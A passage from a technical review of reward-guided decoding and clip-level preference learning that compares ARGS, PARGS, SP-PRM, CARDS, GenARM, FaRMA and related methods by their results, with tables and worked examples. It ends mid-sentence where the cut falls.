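Taranovic and colleagues compared this with weighting each action by its own score. They tested both methods on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with two kinds of scoring network. The average success rates were as follows.

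| Comparisons | Simple network, clip weights | Simple network, step weights | Transformer, clip weights | Transformer, step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

The undetected constant c cannot explain the gap, because adding it to every step multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. This is true for both equal-length clips and single actions. The gap probably arises because the comparisons constrain the total reward over a clip much better than the rewards of its individual steps. With 500 comparisons, the Preference Transformer reached 73.5%, while imitating all the recorded behaviour reached 57.3%.

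The test conditions suited PAWS in two ways. The preference labels came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which correspond to advantages, and PAWS assumes that people judge by advantage. The recorded behaviour came from four policies of different quality, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights to do better when a clip mixes good and bad actions, because PAWS does not separate them.

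In a smaller test with human labels, ten people each made 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. The two versions of PAWS opened a door 86% and 82% of the time, against 77% for the best alternative. Their lead on pressing a button was one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, has no reward model. It cuts the current policy's runs into clips and collects several votes on each pair. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns the share of votes into a difference in value, so a 73% majority means a difference of about 1. SP3O then makes the policy more likely to take the actions in the better clip, in proportion to this difference. Assmus and colleagues assume that people also consider what will happen after the clip. Under this assumption, they prove that, for a policy close to the one that produced the clips, this update pushes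 in the same direction as improving the whole run.

The experiments compared SP3O on three simulated robots with three other methods that also do without a reward model but compare whole runs. On each robot, SP3O with at least one of its clip lengths beat all three at the longest time limit. However, the simulated feedback was generous, with 50 votes per pair from a labeller that had access to the reward the policy actually earned after each clip. The experiments also did not include a reward model trained on clips, so they do not show whether SP3O improves on Christiano and colleagues' approach. SP3O also needs new comparisons throughout training, which would be expensive with human labellers.

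Assmus and colleagues also used SP3O to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, less toxic. An automatic toxicity detector compared single sentences for SP3O and whole continuations for the other methods. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did about as well as P3O, the method it extends. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the methods that compared whole continuations slowed down.

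### How long should a clip be?

Very short clips waste people's time. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening, after which the time they took grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held, because longer clips were less informative per frame.

Knox and colleagues (2022) varied clip length from 1 to 20 moves in 30 random gridworlds, using simulated labels. When both the labels and the learner used partial return, longer clips clearly helped if the labels were free of mistakes and helped somewhat if they weren't. The regret model benefited little or not at all. It did better than partial return with most short clips, but at 20 moves the two did about equally well. One reason may be that a longer clip shows more of the consequences that the regret model otherwise has to infer. These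 experiments fixed the number of comparisons, so longer clips also gave the learner more behaviour to learn from.

Taranovic and colleagues varied clip length while keeping the total number of recorded steps roughly constant. Weighting individual steps worked much worse once clips were longer than one step, and most of the decline occurred by about 16 steps. Weighting whole clips remained much more stable. In another test, they trained the scoring model on 64-step clips and then used it to weight shorter pieces of behaviour. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step pieces to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The model trained on long clips was therefore less useful for judging shorter ones, even when those were still several steps long.

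A common way to get more preference data is to cut shorter clips out of a labelled pair and give them the original pair's label, as *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) does. These labels may be wrong, because the person may have preferred the original clip for something that happened outside the cut. *S-EPOA* also reports that human labels agree with the true reward less often when two clips have similar total rewards. Asking people to label the short clips directly may therefore produce more mistakes, since shorter clips leave less room for the totals to differ.

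For SP3O, Assmus and colleagues derive a formula for the trade-off. If people watch N time steps in total, divided into clips of length L, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value from those clips is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

Here γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest error people make in judging what will happen after a clip ends. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer clips. The second shrinks because the part people have to guess lies further in the future and is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10, on a scale where the highest possible value is 100, the bounds are as follows.

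| Clip length | Error bound, 100,000 steps watched | Error bound, 400,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 11.0 | 5.8 |

Of these three lengths, 100 steps is best with the smaller budget and 300 with the larger one. Assmus and colleagues tested lengths from 5 to 40 steps on a simulated running robot with six labelling budgets, and the best length also rose with the budget.

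## Can a reward model trained on finished responses score an unfinished one?

Half a sentence differs from a finished answer more than a short robot clip differs from a long one. Rashid and colleagues proved that training on finished answers leaves the scores of unfinished ones, called prefixes, unconstrained. Researchers have measured how badly real reward models score prefixes, but they disagree.

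### How ARGS chooses a token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use an ordinary reward model to help choose every token. At each position, the base model proposes its k most likely next tokens. Each candidate gets the usual score for reward-guided decoding, which is its log-probability plus w times the reward of the prefix with that token attached. The greedy version takes the highest-scoring candidate. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, describes the first term as the raw logit, from which the model computes the probability. At any one position, logits and log-probabilities differ by the same amount for every candidate, so both lead to the same choice.

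Suppose a user wants advice on job interviews, the answer so far is "You should", and w is 1.5. These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Reward of the longer prefix | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be | 0.40 | −0.92 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| prepare | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| ask | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.3 | −0.35 |

The base model alone would write "be", but ARGS writes "prepare" and repeats the procedure for the next position. With this weight, one extra point of reward makes up for a token being about 4.5 times less likely.

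Khanov and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA-7B model with k = 10 and answers of up to 128 tokens. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The average reward of the finished answers rose from 5.73 to 6.87, as scored by the same reward model that had guided generation. GPT-4, comparing answers to 300 prompts, rated the guided answer at least as good as the greedy one 64% of the time. The figure against random sampling was 54 to 55%.

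So prefix scores were somewhat useful. But when Khanov and colleagues kept raising the weight w, the average reward of the finished answers peaked and then fell. If prefix scores predicted final scores well, giving them more weight should have kept raising the reward for longer. The researchers suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward over coherence. One of their sample answers, about winter gloves, contains seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also".

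### How often do prefixes come out in the right order?

Xie and colleagues cut both responses in each of a set of HH-RLHF pairs to the same number of tokens, then counted how often a reward model gave the higher score to the opening of the response that people had preferred. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

A perfect score was not possible, since even on complete pairs from the same dataset, the reward model that Khanov and colleagues trained picked the preferred response only about 75% of the time. Early text also often contains little evidence of which answer will turn out better. When Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare prefixes, these judges agreed with the label on the finished pair less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. (The first figure may be below 50% because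 two identical openings count as a disagreement.) The reward models agreed with the judges' choices between prefixes more than 65% of the time at every length. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the lack of evidence in the early text itself.

Newer reward models are not obviously better at this. Nikulkov found that Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 reward models performed near chance even on prefixes covering half the response, which contain far more of the evidence.

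### A condition that forces ties

Xie and colleagues propose that a good prefix scorer should satisfy *score consistency*. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each prefix of the first must score at least as high as the prefix of the same length from the second:

r(y¹) ≥ r(y²) implies r(first t tokens of y¹) ≥ r(first t tokens of y²), for every t.

They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a decoder to the highest-scoring response, whether the decoder works by tokens, chunks or sentences. Every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix of the same length, so a decoder can reach that response by choosing a top-scoring option at each step.

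But the condition is too strong. Take the two-token language from earlier, with rewards of 3 for AA, 2 for BA and 0 for AB. AA beats BA, so A must score at least as high as B. BA beats AB, so B must score at least as high as A. The two openings must therefore tie, so their scores give the decoder no basis for choosing the first token. If it picks B, it can no longer reach AA. The proof assumes that the decoder picks the best response's token at every position, so it requires ties to be broken in favor of that token.

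Ties like this would be very common in real text. A can score strictly above B only if every response that begins with A beats every response that begins with B. Almost any short prefix can lead to both good and bad responses, so a reward model that satisfied the condition exactly would have to give nearly all of them the same score.

### What SP-PRM does in practice

The training method that Xie and colleagues built on this idea, SP-PRM, does not enforce the condition strictly. It works as follows:

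1. Take a pair of complete responses and cut both at the same random point. Repeat this for several cut points, about five per pair on average.
2. Label the opening of the preferred response as the preferred prefix.
3. Score both prefixes with a larger reference reward model, itself trained on complete responses. If it disagrees with the inherited label, discard the pair.
4. Weight each remaining pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's implied choice, a measure of how unsure that choice is. A score gap of 0.5 gives a weight of about 1.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 5.2.
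5. Fine-tune the smaller reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Without the filter and weights, this procedure trains the model to score a prefix by how often it belongs to the winning response, a kind of average over endings. In the two-token language, BB also has a reward of 2. If all pairs are equally common and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, responses starting with A win about 43% of their comparisons with responses starting with B. Training would then score A about 0.3 lower than B, even though the best response starts with A.

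The third step is somewhat circular, because it uses a reward model trained on finished text to judge unfinished text, but it turned out to be essential. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided model's. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers from HH-RLHF prompts. Beam search here means keeping the eight best partial answers at each stage.

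| Decoding method | Original reward model | SP-PRM | SP-PRM without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search, one token at a time | 61.7 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, 30 tokens at a time | 68.0 | 74.3 | 64.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

Retraining the reward model on truncated pairs without filtering them made it worse in 11 of the 12 combinations tested, which covered six decoding methods and two base models. One answer written with this retrained model, a recipe for scrambled eggs, ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." A likely reason for the decline is that a random cut can fall after only a few words, where the label inherited from the full responses is little better than chance.

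The full method helped in most cases, but the pattern of gains is odd if it works by fixing granularity mismatch. ARGS scores a prefix at every token and should have benefited most, yet it gained less than a point with this base model and under three with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-64, which never scores a prefix, gained six and almost five points respectively. Some of the improvement must have another source, perhaps the larger reference model, whose judgements the smaller model partly learns through the filter and weights. The direct measure, agreement with the finished order, also changed only a little and was still about 65% at 50 tokens after retraining.

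On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, ARGS cut the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% unguided to 45.5%. With SP-PRM it rose to 52.5%, still slightly below the unguided score. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 61.5% to 55% with ARGS and rose to 61% with SP-PRM. Prefix scores may not be the only cause, since best-of-8 with the original reward model also lowered the smaller model's accuracy, to 50.5%. Beam search over 30-token chunks did better, and SP-PRM raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 61% with the smaller model and from 65.5% to 68% with the larger.

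### Scores that jump from sentence to sentence

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tracked a reward model's score as an answer grew. In an explanation of statistical variance written by Llama 3 8B, the score fell by 6.13 points when the answer reached a sentence that introduces a formula and ends in a colon. The score then rose by 0.56 with the formula and by 4.12 with the start of the list explaining its symbols. In an answer about Python, a line of example code lowered the score by 2.57 points.

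Some of these jumps make sense if the reward model treats each prefix as the entire answer, since an answer that stops just before a promised formula is a bad one. But this doesn't explain why the Python answer gained 3.05 points on reaching the bare word "Example:". Qiu and colleagues printed the details for only two responses, so these swings illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

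They also sampled many answers to a single prompt, of up to 192 tokens each, and found barely any correlation between the score of the first third and the score of the full answer. Cutting at the end of a semantically complete segment instead helped only slightly.

TreeBoN tests the practical effect with a search method of the same name. The method starts 128 answers, writes a quarter of each, keeps the best 32 and continues each of those in four different ways, repeating this until the answers are complete. When an ordinary reward model chose which answers to keep, GPT-4 judged the result better than a standard best-of-128 answer 50.5 to 53% of the time, depending on the maximum length. The margin of error was about three points, so this was roughly a draw with equal compute. Even a draw suggests that the prefix scores contained some information. Pruning at random should do worse than best-of-128,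 because the surviving answers share their openings and so offer less variety.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a version that replaces the reward model during pruning with a score from a policy trained by direct preference optimisation. The score adds up the log ratios of each token's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the model from which training started, giving earlier tokens more weight. In theory, the unweighted sum over a prefix equals the prefix's soft value minus the prompt's, up to a constant factor, so it is meaningful partway through an answer. This version won about 62 to 64% of comparisons at lengths of 192 and 384 tokens, but only 51% at 768 with one of the two trained policies. Qiu and colleagues note that the score can only compare prefixes of equal length.

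### Cutting where a thought ends

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that ordinary reward models score unfinished text well if the text stops in a sensible place. Their method, CARDS, finds such places using the base model's uncertainty, which is usually higher at the start of a new phrase than in the middle of one. CARDS ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold, which divides a typical answer into 5 to 10 segments.

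The reward model then scores everything written so far, including the new segment. If the score r reaches a threshold τ, CARDS keeps the segment. If not, CARDS keeps it with probability exp((r − τ) / β) and otherwise writes a new one. With Li and colleagues' setting of β = 0.7, CARDS keeps a segment about half the time when the score is 0.5 below the threshold. The threshold rises as the answer grows because they found that longer prefixes score higher on average. A fixed threshold would be too strict early on or too lenient later.

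On HH-RLHF, Li and colleagues' reward model ranked prefixes cut in this way almost as accurately as complete responses, and more accurately than prefixes of fixed length. The prefix scores also correlated strongly with the final scores, and the correlation grew with prefix length. They found the same pattern with a second reward model and dataset. The exact cutting rule may not matter much. When they ended segments at full stops instead, GPT-4's ratings were slightly higher, at 7.80 out of 10 against 7.66, though the base model used about 55% more computation.

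Scoring segments also takes much less computation than scoring tokens. In the CARDS paper's tests with LLaMA-7B, ARGS made 5,120 calls to the reward model for a 128-token answer with 40 candidates per position, while CARDS made about 39. CARDS made more calls to the base model because it rewrites rejected segments, but it finished 100 answers in 76 minutes, compared with 239 for ARGS. GPT-4 also rated the CARDS answers higher, at 6.28 against 5.82.

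Scores from a second reward model, which was not used to guide generation, suggest that steering every token can exploit quirks of the guiding reward model. With Mistral-7B as the base model, ARGS raised the guiding model's average score from 5.05 to 8.85 compared with unguided answers, but the second model's average fell from 6.05 to 2.05. CARDS raised the guiding model's average to 12.49, while the second model's average stayed about the same, at 6.14. The evidence against ARGS is mixed, since GPT-4 rated its answers above the unguided ones and the drop did not occur with LLaMA-7B.

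### Dropping weak drafts early

A system can also use prefix scores only to decide which drafts to abandon. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with far more drafts than a graphics processor could hold at full length, for example 5,000. Whenever memory is about to run out, the reward model scores all the partial drafts, and the system drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It continues the rest and returns the finished draft with the highest score. On a single processor, this method reached rewards that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match.

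To show why it works, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Dropping every answer whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. This is a best case, because nobody can know that cut-off in advance. They illustrate the idea with a request for help stealing from a bank account, where one draft opens with a refusal and another starts to explain how hackers work. Those drafts are easy to distinguish from the first sentence, but two competent explanations of variance may differ only near the end.

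Early rejection has also worked within single reasoning steps. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies process reward models to steps that are still being written. The mid-step scores correlated with the final scores at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64. This mismatch is milder than scoring the opening of a whole answer, because a step is short and most of it may already be written after 64 tokens.

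AdaSearch, another 2025 method, generates text in blocks and spends more of its sampling budget on the early ones. It also improved on best-of-N, which would be hard to explain if scores for early text were pure noise. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It found that reward models trained on truncated preference data can match models trained on the full responses, so the early part of a response often contains most of what people's choices depend on. But those models were trained on truncated text, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained only on finished responses can use that information.

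### How far do the results conflict?

The studies measured different things, on prefixes of very different lengths.

| Test | Text scored | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | First 5 or 50 tokens | People's choice between the finished responses | 57% or 60% agreement |
| Qiu and colleagues | First third, one prompt | Final score | Barely any correlation |
| Li and colleagues | Prefixes that end with a complete segment | Final score | Strong correlation |
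| Sun and colleagues | First 256 tokens, one prompt | Final score | Substantial correlation |
| Early rejection with process reward models | First 32 or 64 tokens of a step | Final score | Correlation of 0.78 or above 0.90 |

Part of the conflict is a matter of units. If prefix scores and final scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, two random responses come out in the same order both times with probability

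1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

A correlation of 0.31 therefore corresponds to 60% agreement, 0.78 to 78% and 0.90 to 86%. The same relationship can sound close to useless when reported as 60% agreement and weak but real when reported as a correlation of 0.31.

Xie and colleagues also compared prefix scores with people's choices, which is a harder test because even the reward model's final scores match those choices only about 75% of the time. If the model's errors on finished pairs are unrelated to whether the order changes between prefix and end, the prefix scores' 60% agreement with people implies that prefix and final scores agree on the order about 70% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The true figure is probably lower, since the pairs that a model ranks correctly tend to be clear-cut, and their order is also less likely to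 change. Still, the most-quoted unfavourable result is compatible with a moderate correlation like those the favourable studies report.

The disagreement between Qiu and colleagues and Li and colleagues is harder to explain, because they used the same LLaMA-7B reward model and the same entropy threshold. One possible cause is that Qiu and colleagues compared answers to a single prompt, while Li and colleagues used a whole dataset. Some prompts get high scores whatever the answer is, so pooling prompts can create a correlation between prefix and final scores even when there is none within each prompt. Suppose prefix and final scores both average 8 for half the prompts and 2 for the other half, and vary independently within each prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled correlation is 0.9, but the prefix scores would not help a decoder choose between two answers to the same prompt.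 But a single prompt is weak evidence of a general failure, and Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation within one prompt, using longer prefixes and a different reward model.

How a system uses the scores matters at least as much as how accurate they are. If a system starts with 100 drafts and drops the half with the lowest prefix scores, the draft with the highest final score survives about 78% of the time when the correlation between prefix and final scores is 0.3, and about 96% of the time when it is 0.59. Pruning works with mediocre scores because the best draft only has to rank in the top half, and the system makes its final choice among complete answers. Each additional round of pruning is another chance to lose the best draft.

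Choosing every token is much harder. The tests in the table compare whole drafts, or prefixes that may have diverged many tokens earlier. ARGS compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, so the real differences in quality are usually tiny, and random variation in the scores can easily exceed them. It also makes up to 128 of these choices in a row and cannot revise earlier ones. None of these correlations measures how well a reward model compares prefixes that differ by one token, so even a value of 0.9 between drafts would not guarantee that it can.

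## Does training the reward model on unfinished text repair it?

ARGS uses a reward model trained only on finished responses. Training it on prefixes too requires a target score for each prefix, but people have judged only the finished responses. Researchers have given each prefix the finished response's score, averaged the scores of the endings that a base model would write, restricted how reward can be spread over tokens, and looked for the best ending still reachable from the prefix.

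### Copying the label of the finished response

In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proposed PARGS, which cuts the preferred and the rejected response after the same number of tokens, i, and applies the usual loss to the two openings:

loss = −log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected)).

Their Lemma 2 states what the resulting scores mean. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

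σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) = probability that response 1 beats response 2, given how each begins.

A prefix scores well if responses that begin with it tend to win. If responses with one prefix beat responses with another 70% of the time, training pushes the two prefixes' scores about 0.85 apart.

The equation can't always hold exactly, because each prefix has only one score. Suppose prefix P leads equally often to responses worth 3 and 0, prefix Q always leads to a response worth 2, and prefix R always leads to one worth 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P beats Q 43% of the time and Q beats R 88% of the time. Scores that fit both figures imply that P beats R 85% of the time, but the true figure is 73%, so training has to compromise between the three win rates.

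A more practical objection is that with inherited labels, a later mistake counts against a sound opening. The opening's wins and losses would average out if it appeared in many responses, but after the first few words, a prefix usually appears in only one or a few responses in the dataset. Any averaging therefore depends on the network giving similar openings similar scores.

In 2025, Rashid and colleagues proved that PARGS can prefer a prefix that leads to worse responses, even with perfect training. In their example of three comparisons, the best response (Gold) beats another (Silver), and Silver beats two poor responses. Gold and the two poor responses share an opening. That opening wins only one of the three comparisons against Silver's opening, so PARGS scores it about 0.69 lower, although it is the only opening that leads to Gold.

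Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had already copied labels onto prefixes, but with numerical labels instead of comparisons. They trained GPT-2 Small to predict a label between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity of an online comment, from every prefix of the text. The squared error after t tokens counts in proportion to t:

loss = Σ t · (r(first t tokens) − label)² / Σ t.

Each prefix is weighted in proportion to its length, so the four prefixes of a four-token text get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the weight. The best prediction for a prefix is a weighted average of the labels of the texts that begin with it. Short texts dominate this average. If each text's loss counts equally and a 10-token text shares an opening with a 100-token text, the 10-token text has about 92 times as much influence on the opening's score.

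When Deng and Raffel used this model to steer GPT-2 Large, it reduced toxicity more than any other method they compared, including several that retrain the language model. But toxicity is a favourable case because a single toxic phrase can determine the label regardless of what follows. The continuations were also at most 20 tokens long.

### What the PARGS decoder samples from

Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper relates PARGS to RLHF. For each length i, imagine running RLHF on texts of exactly i tokens, with the prefix score as the reward. Call the ideal policy for that length πᵢ. PARGS then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

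πᵢ(prefix + token) / πᵢ₋₁(prefix).

The two probabilities in this ratio come from policies optimised for different lengths. The ratio would be a policy's next-token probability if both came from that policy, but since they don't, PARGS does not generally reproduce any single RLHF policy. Rashid and colleagues accept this trade-off because computing the exact next-token probabilities of a full-response RLHF policy requires summing over exponentially many endings.

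The proof doesn't depend on how PARGS trains its scores. The same ratio applies to ARGS, or to any other prefix scorer used in the same decoding formula, so the theorem doesn't show that the scores are good. In the earlier two-token language, the ideal RLHF policy starts with A 59% of the time, while decoding with exact PARGS scores and the same weight would start with A 43% of the time.

### How well PARGS works

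The 2024 paper tested PARGS on summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), dialogue (HH-RLHF) and general instructions (UltraFeedback). A separate reward model, trained on full responses, scored the outputs.

| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
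| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

On TL;DR, PARGS clearly beat ARGS and came close to PPO without changing the language model. On dialogue, its lead over ARGS was less than half the standard error of either score. Best-of-10 clearly won on dialogue and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 also preferred its answers to those of PARGS, by 53% to 36% and 52% to 29% respectively. An English-to-German translation test with Gemma-2B was inconclusive. PARGS scored 33.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 31.7 for unguided decoding and 29.4 for ARGS, but the reported errors were about 3.5 points each.

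Like ARGS, PARGS produces worse responses when the decoder gives the reward model's scores too much weight, even though its reward model was trained on prefixes. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, raising the reward weight from 2.0 to 2.5 cut the average reward from 3.88 to 2.65.

PARGS's advantage over ARGS on TL;DR nearly disappeared when Rashid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. PARGS averaged 1.56 and ARGS 1.46, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.16. Unfiltered inherited labels also did poorly in Xie and colleagues' tests of SP-PRM. The evidence that PARGS outperforms ARGS therefore comes mainly from one dataset and a small language model from 2019.

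### Averaging over the base model's endings

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give two ways to train a prefix scorer on the average reward of the base model's endings:

- CD-FUDGE has the base model write a response and uses its final reward as the target for every prefix.
- CD-Q uses the scorer's own predictions one token later, averaged with the base model's probabilities. If the base model writes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and the scorer gives these extensions 1 and −4, the target is 0. Only finished responses get their target from the real reward.

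CD-FUDGE copies a final score onto every prefix, much as Deng and Raffel did. But the base model writes all the endings, so the average score for a prefix is the base model's value function. CD-Q can also learn from text that the base model didn't write, because its training target already includes the base model's probabilities.

The results for token-by-token guidance conflict. Using the small PaLM 2-XXS model, Mudgal and colleagues found that such guidance barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among blocks of up to 32 tokens helped substantially but did not match best-of-N. Their scorers picked the preferred of two finished responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied the training signal. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data caused this gap.

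*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) estimates the same average but trains the scorer on a blend of final rewards and its own predictions from later in the text, a technique known as TD(λ). With 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, this token-by-token method roughly matched best-of-128 on summaries and dialogue, using at most a sixth of the computation. On dialogue it also balanced reward and drift better than a version trained only on final rewards, so the training method may explain part of the conflict. The scorer's accuracy does seem to matter. Tripling the training data cut its squared error from 0.85 to 0.68, measured against prefix values estimated by completing each partial answer ten times, and raised the reward of the guided text from 0.29 to 0.41.

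The main theoretical objection is that the guided decoder, not the base model, writes the rest of the response. *Q♯* (2025) points out that neither controlled decoding nor Value Augmented Sampling is guaranteed to reach the ideal RLHF policy, and proposes learning the soft value instead of the plain average. The soft value still depends on the base model's endings, so if the goal is to reproduce RLHF, Rashid and colleagues (2025) go too far in objecting to any such dependence.

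Han and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that alignment usually needs only small changes to the base model. When the guided policy stays close to the base model, the plain average approximates the soft value well.

Stronger guidance also leads the decoder to prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so the scorer has seen few examples like them. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) identifies this as a major source of error. Its method refines the scorer over several rounds, training it on text with increasingly high rewards. This brings the training data closer to the text the decoder produces, but each round requires more training.

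### Restricting the form of the reward

GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives prefixes no labels. It learns from finished pairs, like an ordinary reward model, but the reward must be a sum of log-probabilities from a second language model, π_r:

r(response) = Σ log π_r(token | prompt, prefix).

During decoding, each token's probability is proportional to π(token) · π_r(token)ʷ, where π is the frozen base model and w the weight.

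This avoids the ambiguity of Theorem 1 because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Raising one token's probability lowers those of its alternatives, so reward can't move freely between positions. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for finished responses, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one π_r. Up to such a constant, the score of a prefix is then the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all its possible endings.

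That sum includes a vast number of endings that no dataset compares. It also gives no extra weight to endings the base model is likely to write. In the two-token language, if the base model followed A with another A only 10% of the time, the ideal RLHF policy would start with A 28% of the time, but an exact GenARM would still do so 59% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that GenARM can represent any RLHF policy, but their proof applies to the probabilities of whole responses, and multiplying two models' probabilities one token at a time does not generally give the same result.

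On HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B, GenARM beat ARGS by 65% to 26% and direct preference optimisation by 48% to 45%, with GPT-4 as the judge. When a 7-billion-parameter GenARM model guided the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that direct preference optimisation brings to the large model, measured by win rates against the smallest Tulu 2. ARGS produced gibberish in this test at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4.

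GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons at every model size, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected win rate against GPT-4. Xu and colleagues did not test mathematics or code. *UniARM* (2026) extends the same form of reward to several objectives at once.

### Aiming for the best ending

FaRMA is the method that Rashid and colleagues built in 2025 on their proposal to score a prefix by its best possible ending. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs and a second loss on prefixes:

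loss = ½ · (V(prefix) − highest V(prefix + token) over all tokens)².

An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary to find that maximum. FaRMA scores them all in one call. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, no prefix scores higher than a prefix of the best response.

As with score consistency, near-ties would be common in real text, so the base model would mostly determine the early tokens. The highest of tens of thousands of imperfect scores also tends to be too high.

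The results are better than these objections suggest. On TL;DR with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, FaRMA averaged 2.05, the same as PPO, while controlled decoding averaged 1.15 and the unguided model 0.98. On dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, FaRMA averaged 1.80, PARGS 1.63 and CARDS 1.92. The test used 50 prompts and the standard errors were nearly 0.2, so it doesn't show which of the three is best. CARDS uses an ordinary reward model and only chooses better places to cut the text, so the dialogue results give little evidence that training on prefixes was necessary.

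### Compute and portability

Most prefix scorers need one call per candidate token. In the 2025 tests, PARGS made about 58 calls to the language model and 584 to the reward model for each summary, whereas FaRMA made about 53 of each. Generating 100 summaries took 31 minutes with PARGS, 5 with FaRMA and 2 with a model trained by PPO.

The relative size of the two models matters just as much. Deng and Raffel estimate that guidance with GPT-2 Small as the reward model multiplies the computation needed for decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B. Timings also depend heavily on the implementation. Li and colleagues found CARDS about three times as fast as ARGS, but Xu and colleagues found that CARDS took 87 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS took 8.

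The methods also differ in what happens when a developer replaces the base model.

| Method | Endings that determine a prefix's score | With a new base model |
|---|---|---|
| PARGS | Those in the preference data | Reusable |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | Those in the labelled texts | Reusable |
| Controlled decoding, Value Augmented Sampling | Those the old base model writes | Retraining needed in theory |
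| GenARM | All possible endings, favouring high reward | Reusable with the same vocabulary |
| FaRMA | The best possible ending | Reusable with the same vocabulary |

PARGS is reusable because it never samples from the base model, but its scores still depend on who wrote the responses in the preference data. If those writers often continued a good opening badly, PARGS gives that opening a low score even when the new model would finish it well.

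Controlled decoding has been more portable than the theory suggests. Mudgal and colleagues took a scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS and used it, without retraining, to choose blocks of text from two larger PaLM 2 models. It performed about as well as best-of-N. All three models belong to the same family, so they may well finish a given prefix in similar ways. Han and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer on GPT-3.5's responses and used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. Using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, the scorer raised GPT-3.5's success rate with a home-search tool from 63% to 85%.

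### Scoring only finished text

A decoder can also avoid prefix scores by rewriting complete answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, use this procedure:

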